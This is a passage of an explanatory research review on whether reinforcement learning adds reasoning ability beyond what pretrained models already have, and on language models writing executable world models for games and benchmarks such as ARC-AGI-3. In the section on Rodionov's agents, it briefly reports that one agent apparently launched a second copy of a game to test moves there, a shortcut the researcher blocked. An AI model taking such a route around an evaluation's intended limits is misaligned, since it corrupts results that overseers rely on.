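If RL only selects, the base model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a test of $N$ problems, where the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt,

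$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a base model solves each of the two problems on a test 10% of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 10%. With seven attempts, the base model scores 52%, while the trained model can't exceed 50%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves almost everything. The base model overtakes the trained one because RL made the first problem much easier for the model but left it unable to solve the second.

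Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. With one attempt the RL-trained versions did better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models usually caught up and overtook them. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

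| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In this table, the model had made most of its gain on new problems by step 150, and its score with 256 attempts had fallen by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16 points on the problems it was practising but only 3 on new ones, and its score on new problems with 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training too long on too few problems. The crossing also doesn't happen with every algorithm. A model trained with Reinforce++ finished at 69.7% on new problems with 256 attempts, slightly above the base model.

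With 256 attempts at a maths problem, a model could reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school maths, and for five of six from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The results for programming were similar, and luck is a less likely explanation there because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

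The researchers also compared which problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved only one task that the base model had not.

This is good evidence that RL in these experiments mostly selected among solutions the pretrained model could already produce, but pass@256 is a generous measure of ability. An agent that books the correct train ticket once in 256 attempts has not really learned to book tickets. A model with that success rate is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt.

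Whether RL helps on a problem may depend on how often the base model already gets it right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a wrong one more often. One likely reason is that a rare correct answer is often missing from the small group of solutions sampled during training, so it isn't reinforced, while training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied.

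### Matching RL without training the model

If the ability is already in the base model, it might be reachable without any reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried making the base model favour the solutions to which it assigns the highest probability. They raised the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to one. Three solutions with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% would then have probabilities of 61%, 19% and 19%.

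Applying the same idea to one token at a time can steer the model away from the most probable solution. Suppose the two 30% solutions begin with the same word, and the most probable solution begins with another. The shared word starts with a probability of 60%, and the fourth power raises this to 84%, so the model will usually choose it and rule out the most probable solution. Working with whole solutions avoids this, but there are far too many to list. Karan and Du therefore had the model write a stretch of text, go back to a random point and write a new continuation. They kept or rejected each new version according to the probability the model assigned it, and repeated this ten times per stretch.

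With a 7-billion-parameter maths model, they got these scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Favouring probable tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Favouring probable solutions | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Favouring probable tokens when sampling from the pretrained model gives two-thirds of the gain from RL on MATH500, without extra computation. Favouring probable whole solutions came close to RL on maths and beat it on programming, which the RL had not covered. This method took about nine times as many tokens, so RL can be seen as doing once, during training, work that sampling has to repeat for every question.

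The method did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME. On the 2024 problems, it scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% when sampling favoured probable solutions and 23.1% after RL. This was partly because the method produced more endless repetition and more solutions that never reached an answer. But the result also suggests that the base model's most probable solutions to hard problems are often wrong, so RL must add some information about which ones to prefer.

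In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, added random noise to each copy's weights, and tested the copies on a small set of problems. The best 50 then answered new questions by majority vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this method mostly matched or beat the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO with the same amount of training computation.

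Random changes almost never improve an untrained network, and the method scored near zero without pretraining. It did not help GPT-2 either, which fits the suspicion that the model behind CALM was too small. Gan and Isola saw a similar pattern in a small network that predicts curves. Random changes did not help before pretraining, but after pretraining on many kinds of curve, some randomly changed copies of the network fitted a straight line much better than the original. After pretraining on straight lines alone, there was nothing left to improve.

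The comparison with RL was uneven, however, because 50 models voted on each question while the RL-trained model answered once. Voting helped the RL-trained models too. Gan and Isola found that 19 points of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, came from correcting the format of answers and 12 came from correcting wrong answers. Much of GRPO's gain also came from correcting format.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) later found that changing the weights was unnecessary. The study instead gave each "copy" of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% by itself. Voting among copies with randomly perturbed weights raised this to 80.7%, and voting among copies with random token preferences raised it to 81.3%. Voting among ordinary samples from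 the unchanged model, with no selection of copies, reached 77.7%.

So most of the gain came from taking a vote among varied answers, and the altered models were probably not experts in any interesting sense. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) supports this. It repeated the search on 18 models, and on average only a fifth of the copies that scored best on the first set of problems still beat the original model on a second set.

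These results strengthen the case that the base model already has much of the ability, since an unchanged model can produce the same gains. But voting works only when answers are short enough to compare, such as the solution to an equation. It also can't be used to choose among actions the model has already taken, such as sending an email.

### A few decisions and a few weights

Zhang and colleagues also studied where an RL-trained model's choices differ from its base model's. On 120 AIME problems, they had the base model write the text except where the two models' first choices for the next token differed, where they used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination solved 18.4% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. This was about 90% of the gain from RL training.

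The first borrowed token was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word alone raised its score to 13.2%. Apparently, part of what RL had taught the model was just to open in the style of someone about to think carefully. The later choices mattered more, and the base model could not supply them. When it used its own first choice at the points of disagreement, it scored only 14.7%.

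The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution once something else makes the important decisions, but those decisions may still be hard. A weak chess player who could ask a grandmaster about one or two moves per game would win more often, but would not have known which moves to play without help.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, has produced similar findings. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to sort the steps in models' reasoning into types. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, while signals from the trained model determined when to activate each type of step inside the base model. For models trained by RL, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement. The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use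 mechanisms it already has, whereas training on another model's written reasoning gives it new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RL changes a model's outputs much more than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Yue and colleagues found the same contrast between RL and imitation in the models' performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. R1 had developed its reasoning largely through RL, so this result is weaker evidence against RL than it seems. Yue and colleagues did not test whether R1 could solve problems that its base model could not.

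Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues also reported in 2025 that RL altered only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, across a range of models and algorithms. This result and the finding that training 13 numbers was enough to improve a model's school maths suggest that a small adjustment can have a large effect. But the number of changed weights is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding can erase very small updates, and a small change to some weights can matter more than a large change to others.

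### Abilities that the base model doesn't show

ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, is the main early evidence that RL does more than select among solutions a model can already produce. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, several times longer than was usual. They report that the trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed at no matter how many attempts it had, and they conclude that long enough RL can discover entirely new solutions. Their starting model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so the study doesn't measure what RL adds to a plain base model.

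Byrnes is not convinced, because ProRL's graphs stop at 256 attempts, and failing 256 times doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. A base model with a 10% chance of getting each of 20 steps right would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts too. If RL merely raised that chance to 95% per step, Byrnes would not call the result a new solution.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) created almost exactly this situation. They invented four systems of rules for combining symbols. In one, letters stand for numbers that wrap around after 26, so combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They used RL to train several models of up to 12 billion parameters on single combinations only, then tested them on chains of two to five.

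Before training, the models failed some of the chains in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the chains they solved that often. The success rate on a whole chain was close to the product of the success rates on its steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 30% to 70%, its success rate on a five-step chain rises from 0.24% to 17%.

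Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because, by their definition, a model lacks an ability if it fails in exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Although the systems looked unfamiliar, one was equivalent to ordinary addition and another was based on the Rubik's cube, so the models may well have had the necessary concepts already.

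Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether concepts were the hard part. In the experiment, RL made existing steps reliable, as the claim about missing concepts predicts. But performance on whole tasks matters more to anyone deciding what to trust an agent with, and the difference there between 0.24% and 17% is substantial.

Other experiments are harder to explain as better execution of single steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it on problems that apply two operations in a row. The model got better at chains longer than those it had practised, and the skill carried over to a different kind of puzzle. Neither RL on single operations nor training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-step problems helped much with long chains.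 The model trained with RL on two-step problems had apparently learned something general about combining operations, which it had not learned from the operations themselves.

RL can also add new abilities while reducing the total number of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the average hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains beyond the base model, from controlling the order of the training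 problems.

This means that the curves reported by Yue and colleagues show a model's gains minus its losses, so a model may still have learned something even if its curve falls. It also means that the limit they found is partly due to how the problems were chosen.

### Changing what comes before RL

Experiments on existing models can't control what those models were trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The researchers chose which operations and which settings, such as a zoo or a school, appeared at each stage of training.

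RL improved the models' results at 128 attempts per problem only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were difficult but not out of reach. If the problems were too easy, RL only made the model more reliable, and if they were too hard, it achieved little. Differences in how hard the problems were for each model may explain why studies of ready-made models disagree.

The tests with new settings bear most directly on missing concepts. RL could not get the models to apply their arithmetic in a setting that pretraining had left out, but the models did well after RL if the setting had made up as little as 1% of the pretraining data. So pretraining had to supply the basic material, but RL could build on a small amount of it. The models were tiny and the settings were artificial, but few other experiments vary the supply of concepts while holding the RL fixed.

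With a fixed budget, the models also did better when some of the computation went into mid-training rather than all of it into RL. In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Apple and elsewhere argue that good mid-training should leave RL with a small set of useful actions and fewer decisions per task. For example, choosing "sort the list first" is one decision, while writing the code for it token by token takes dozens. Their mid-training method, designed around such larger actions, raised the average score on two sets of programming tasks by 8 points over the base model and 4 points over ordinary next-token training. RL afterwards learned faster and reached a higher final level.

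The higher final level counts against the view that RL only reveals abilities the pretrained model already has. It also supports Byrnes's and Millidge's emphasis on the starting policy, because grouping tokens into useful actions depends as much on habit as on concepts.

### Whether text prediction can trap a model

Han and colleagues oppose more pretraining before RL. They argue that learning to predict text may leave a model in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve even though a much better one exists further away. Most text contains the results of thinking but not the thinking. A model that reads many sums can lower its prediction error by learning which symbols tend to follow which, without learning to add. When RL begins, the model explores only near those shortcuts, and the usual penalty for straying from its original behaviour keeps it there.

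Researchers tested several language models on two deliberately awkward programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Befunge programs can run in any direction across a grid. The prompts explained all the rules and included examples, and the tasks would have been trivial in Python. In Brainfuck, most models printed a two-letter word correctly at most 13% of the time, and none could reliably sort five items. In Befunge, most could print words after ten examples, but almost none could calculate a factorial.

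These failures show that the models' knowledge of programming transferred poorly, but they don't show that training on text prediction had put such tasks out of reach. OpenAI's o1, the only model that had gone through extensive RL for reasoning, was the exception. It printed Brainfuck words 64% to 71% of the time and copied a five-character string 95% of the time, when no other model exceeded 9%. If text prediction had limited o1, RL removed at least part of that limit. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are also a poor guide to what later models can do.

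Han and colleagues' experiment with Go is a more direct test. On a 9-by-9 board, they trained one agent by RL from scratch, and others first by imitating top players and then by RL. The agent trained from scratch won 66% of its games against an imitator trained with a mild penalty for straying from human play, and 92% against one trained with a stricter penalty. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of agent could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the imitators' disadvantage in this experiment came mostly from the penalty.

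In StarCraft and Minecraft, a similar penalty made agents much better. The difference probably depends on how easily an agent can find rewards without help. A beginner at 9-by-9 Go that plays against itself wins half its games, so it soon has little to gain from human examples. In StarCraft, useful strategies are hard to find by chance, and an agent that forgets them may never find them again. Web tasks are much more like StarCraft in this respect.

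A third experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. The model got 89% of the test questions right before RL and 93% after. When Han and colleagues first trained the model on questions paired with answers but no reasoning, and then used RL, it got 100% of the training questions right but only 80% of the test questions. It had learned to answer immediately, so RL had no reasoning to reinforce. This is good evidence that imitating answers without reasoning can make a model a worse starting point for RL. But both versions began as the same pretrained model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether pretraining itself does the same.

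Han and colleagues propose starting RL on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary and gradually moving towards natural language. They concede that RL from scratch in natural language is infeasible, that collecting experience is resource-intensive, and that skills from artificial tasks might not transfer. Their proposal therefore assumes that a model needs some kind of prior before RL can work in a rich domain. The disagreement is over where that prior should come from.

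### How far the results apply to larger models

Hardly any of this evidence comes from the most capable systems. The largest models that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, most of the other experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion, and the training runs were short. Companies rarely release the base models behind their best products, so outside researchers can't measure how often those models would succeed in 256 attempts.

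Some findings don't apply to all small models. Many of these studies rely on Alibaba's Qwen models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models kept nearly all their earlier skills during RL, while Llama and Gemma models lost some of theirs. When Karan and Du used RL to train one of Microsoft's Phi models on maths problems, its programming score fell from 21% to 13%. Gan and Isola mention reports of models that improved even when their rewards were random, so a gain after RL may not come from what the reward taught.

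Larger models probably also depend on a good starting point, because a model of any size learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Gan and Isola found that random changes to the weights helped more often in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, which suggests that large models are easier to improve.

The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found is much less likely to carry over. They suggested that more training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might raise it, and the later work on problem selection has partly confirmed this. The models that proved open theorems in 2026 were trained with far more RL than any model in these experiments. A company could learn how much of that ability the base model already had by giving it a very large number of attempts at simpler lemmas from the same proofs and marking the attempts automatically with a proof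 checker.

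## World models that language models write for themselves

Hand-written models worked as long as programmers could list everything that mattered. Since 2024, researchers have had language models write world models as programs, usually in Python, and correct them as evidence comes in. These programs have the same symbolic form as the older models, with named objects, variables and explicit rules. If they work in environments that nobody described in advance, then the older models fell short because of what people left out of them, not because of their symbolic form.

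### How WorldCoder builds and repairs a program

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had an agent write a simulator of the game it was playing. The agent receives a goal in plain English and a list of the objects in view with their properties, such as a door that is locked. It then works in a loop:

1. The agent takes at least ten actions and records what each one did.
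2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reads a sample of the records and writes two Python functions. One predicts the next state and the other predicts the reward.
3. The agent runs the functions on every recorded action. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and repairs the code.
4. An ordinary search algorithm plans with the program, and the agent takes the first step of the plan. About one action in 20 is random.
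5. The agent records the result and goes back to step 3.

The program has to meet two conditions. It must reproduce everything the agent has seen, so that for every recorded state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$,

$$\hat T(s,a) = s' \quad\text{and}\quad \hat R(s,a,s') = r$$

The program must also be optimistic, meaning that some sequence of actions in it leads from the starting state to a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never found a key or earned a reward. GPT-4 might write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. The agent goes to the key, gets no reward, and has to correct the program, but it is now next to the key.

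Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within $D(K+1)$ actions. $D$ is the most actions the agent could need to get from one state to another by the shortest route. $K$ is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others. With $D = 30$ and $K = 20$, the limit is 630 actions. The proof works because each failed plan takes at most $D$ actions and exposes an error that the program can't make again. It assumes that the planner is perfect and that the true rules are among the programs the agent considers.

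In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a working model of the game as a program, based on 50 actions. Deep RL agents needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the program cost about $15 in GPT-4 usage, and the agent could then play without the language model. The agent failed on levels with five or more boxes because its planner could not search far enough.

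GPT-4's training data certainly included text about Sokoban, and that must have helped. But when Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the moves itself using ReAct, Yao's method of reasoning in words, it solved only 15% of basic levels. Familiarity with the game was therefore not enough without an exact simulator and a search. The researchers also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, a rule unlikely to have been in the training data, and the agent learned to model and use them.

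WorldCoder still depends on a ready-made list of objects, as Schema Networks and EMPA did, and it assumes that nothing happens at random. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), WorldCoder also needed a hand-made rule to guide its search in ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks.

Other researchers have varied the method. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a tree search to decide which draft of the program to extend or repair. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that turns a game's written rules into a simulator, and points out that code gives the same answer every time and can be inspected. *Twin* (2026) replaces the list of objects with raw grids of coloured cells. Its agent starts without knowing the controls or the goal, and may act only once its program reproduces every observation so far.

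### Games without instructions

Grids like these come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has up to five keys and an undo button and can click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, which combine several mechanics and get harder.

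The games require only basic ideas like those EMPA started with, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The designers tried to make other knowledge useless by leaving out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so a player can't identify a key by its shape the way people did in the experiment with redrawn games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level.

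The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needed, $h$, with the number the agent needed, $a$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, so trying everything until something works earns almost nothing. An agent can get a small bonus for outperforming people, and later levels count for more.

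In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. A lack of concepts was not the only reason the score was so low. Researchers at Duke University built a setup that let a model run Python code on the history of its moves. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this setup and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without it.

### What the contests' winners used

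ARC Prize has also held contests for purpose-built agents. StochasticGoose won the summer 2025 preview contest, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small network trained by RL to predict which actions would change the picture. Blind Squirrel, which built a map of the states it had visited, came second with 6.71%. Both explored efficiently but relied on chance to find a winning sequence. Their scores can't be compared with the language models' scores in March because the games were different.

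The main contest opened in 2026, and the three winners of its first milestone prize all used pretrained models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the top entry, The Duck, in which a language model writes and runs Python as it plays. The Duck comes from the same company as StochasticGoose. Its developers found that hand-crafted tools made it worse, and they credit its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text. The other two winners show a model pictures of the board and ask for the next action. One of them also uses hand-written rules to choose where to click when the model gives no usable answer. ARC Prize published the winners' methods without their scores, so the results show that pretrained models worked best for the contestants but not by how much.

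### GPT-6 Astra's notes and simulators

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups on 55 games that the public can't see. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the second, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

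| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns come from the same model, so Astra had the same concepts from training in each. Keeping its earlier reasoning made a difference of 36 to 81 points. Much of its apparent failure to understand the games came from losing what it had already worked out.

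With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

Astra's notes in the standard setup were small symbolic models. In one game with arms that extend and retract, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the arms. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". "Empty" means that the player is carrying nothing, the kind of variable that the agent in the key world lacked. Astra included it although nobody had told it that the game involved carrying things.

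In a separate setup, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. Astra wrote parsers for the board, search algorithms and models of each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is much the same cycle as WorldCoder's, except that Astra also had to work out what the objects were. The near-perfect scores in the table come from the other setups, so they did not depend on these simulators.

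These results are strong evidence that a symbolic model can succeed in a world its designers never described, as long as the agent can invent new variables. They don't show whether Astra got that ability from pretraining or RL. OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra, so nobody outside the company knows how much RL it received, or whether that RL included similar games. Such training is a realistic concern, because *ARC-AGI-3* notes that when Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark as a grid of numbers, it used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it.

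The games are also much simpler than the web. They are deterministic, have fixed rules and a definite end, and change only when the player moves. A program that reproduces every observation is a reasonable goal in such games, but prices on a live website may change between visits.

### High scores on static puzzles, low scores on games

By November 2026, several companies had models that nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver gets a few examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid:

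| Model | Released (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

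GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 are about one point apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 90 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks use coloured grids and basic ideas about objects, so the ARC-AGI-3 gap probably has more to do with acting than with lacking such ideas. ARC-AGI-2 provides the evidence up front, while an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to decide what to try, guess the goal and remember the results. However, the list doesn't include the setup each model used, and Astra's results show how much that can matter.

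### Whether the model has to be a program

WorldCoder's success might come from using code, from checking the code against experience, or from using a capable language model. Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the company SingularityNET, has tried to separate these explanations. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against past observations and stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58% on the 25 public games. During development, one agent apparently started a second copy of the game to test moves there, which would have given it an exact simulator without having to write one. Rodionov blocked this and discarded the affected results.

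In a follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) built four versions of a simpler agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth also had to check that the program reproduced every past screen exactly. All four could run Python at any time.

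| Model and reasoning effort | Description | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, very high | 41% | 45% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, very high | 73% | 70% | 73% | 75% |

Having to maintain a program made little difference to the score and sometimes lowered it. Checking the program gave the best score every time, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many resources as the written description. A better model with more time to reason mattered more than maintaining or checking a program. The average score rises from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

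With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with only a description completed all 183 public levels and scored 96%, while the version with a checked program scored 99%. OpenAI released the model after the games became public, so its training data may have included them. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones.

Rodionov also cites ARC Prize's study of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some, the agent noticed what an action did in one place but never worked out the general rule. In others, it wrongly applied an idea from a familiar game. So the language models' large stock of concepts sometimes misled them, much as the princess misled human players. Writing the world model as code does not prevent such mistakes, but checking its predictions can expose them.

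### An agent that can read the rules

The source code for many standard RL benchmarks is available, so the agent doesn't need to guess the rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, asked it to write a program that plays the game, and let it test and revise its drafts. The finished program received the same observations as a trained RL agent and ran without the language model.

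They compared these programs with model-free and model-based RL on 16 tasks: StarCraft battles, coordination between moving dots, small grid worlds and simple physics games. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach a target, which was an 80% success rate on the first three tasks and a typical RL agent's weaker result on the last two.

| Task | Fastest RL method | Astra's program |
|---|---|---|
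| Fetch a key and open a door | 400,000 (DreamerV3) | 1,789 |
| Remember an object seen earlier | Target never reached | 1,221 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 1,617,569 (QMIX) | 19,409 |
| Land a spacecraft | 1,100,000 (DreamerV3) | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 (PPO) | 529,773 |

Sparse rewards did little to hinder an agent that could read what the game rewards. When Zhang and colleagues gave a reward only for victory, QMIX, a standard RL method for teams of agents, never won in any of four StarCraft battles. Astra's programs won every game in three of the battles and 56% of games in the fourth.

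Astra did nearly as well without the source code, when it had only a description of the task, the documentation of the controls and the results of its own tests.

| Average over four tasks | Model-free RL | Astra without source code | Astra with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles won | 43% | 92% | 96% |
| Grid worlds solved | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Return in coordination tasks | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
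| Return in physics games | 122 | 195 | 212 |

The source code improved the result on 8 of the 16 tasks, made it slightly worse on 3 and made no difference on 5. Most of Astra's advantage over RL therefore came from what it had learned before the task. This fits the claim about missing concepts, but what Astra had learned may be more specific than concepts. These benchmarks have been public for years, so Astra was probably trained on their code and other people's solutions, and could still use that knowledge when it wasn't given the source code.

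The source code mattered far more in a simulated kitchen, where Astra could not practise and had only recordings of someone else's attempts. The recorded rewards showed that a task was complete but not which one. The code gave the position at which each object counts as finished, so Astra could sort the recordings by completed task, such as moving the kettle or turning on a burner. On the dataset with few complete examples, its programs finished all four tasks in 92% of attempts with the code and 3% without it, almost entirely because the code showed which object was finished.

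Astra's programs were worst at precise movement. On datasets of walking robots they averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best offline RL method, and DreamerV3 beat them at walking on two legs. The source code contains all the physics of these robots, and Astra presumably has concepts such as balance, but neither specifies exactly how hard to push with each joint. Trial and error is a good way to find that out.

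Zhang and colleagues conclude that training with RL on each task need not be the default when the source code is available. They don't show that RL is unnecessary in general, since Astra was trained partly with RL. Source code is also a complete and correct world model, and a railway's customers have no such model of its website.

### Guiding a search and predicting what comes next

A language model can also help an agent that learns its world model from experience. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, combined a small language model with a MuZero-style agent that starts from random weights. The agent plans by searching through imagined futures, and the language model influences only the first move of each search:

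$$P(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{world}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{language}}(a)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{world}}$ is the agent's estimate of which action $a$ is promising, and $\pi_{\text{language}}$ is the language model's. In one text adventure, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. Suppose the agent gives north 70% and west 10%, while the language model gives north 10% and west 80%. The combined estimate is 40% for north and 45% for west, so the search also explores west, where the exit is. After the first move, the states are codes predicted by the learned world model, with no text for the language model to read, so the search relies on the world model alone.

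On four text adventures of the kind CALM played, PriorZero ended with higher scores than the same agent without a language model. On 18 grid-world tasks with written instructions, PriorZero averaged 0.82, only slightly above the other agent's 0.79. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, including one that PriorZero nearly mastered and the agent without a language model never learned.

The language model needed to learn too. When Xiong and colleagues kept it fixed, progress stopped early. When they trained it from the start, using the world model's still-random estimates as feedback, performance on the long game Zork collapsed. Performance also collapsed when they removed the search. A prior was therefore useful mainly when combined with an accurate model of the particular game.

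Xiong and colleagues also tried using a pretrained language model as the world model, but it learned very little. The model received compressed codes instead of text, so the test shows only that its weights were a poor starting point for predicting those codes. Language models may still be good at predicting text, and when an agent works with computers, most of the results of its actions are text.

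When developers train such an agent with RL, they usually train it only on the text it writes and ignore the web pages and error messages it gets back. Learning to predict those pages and messages too would give the agent far more feedback than the reward alone, including feedback about what the buttons on a page do.

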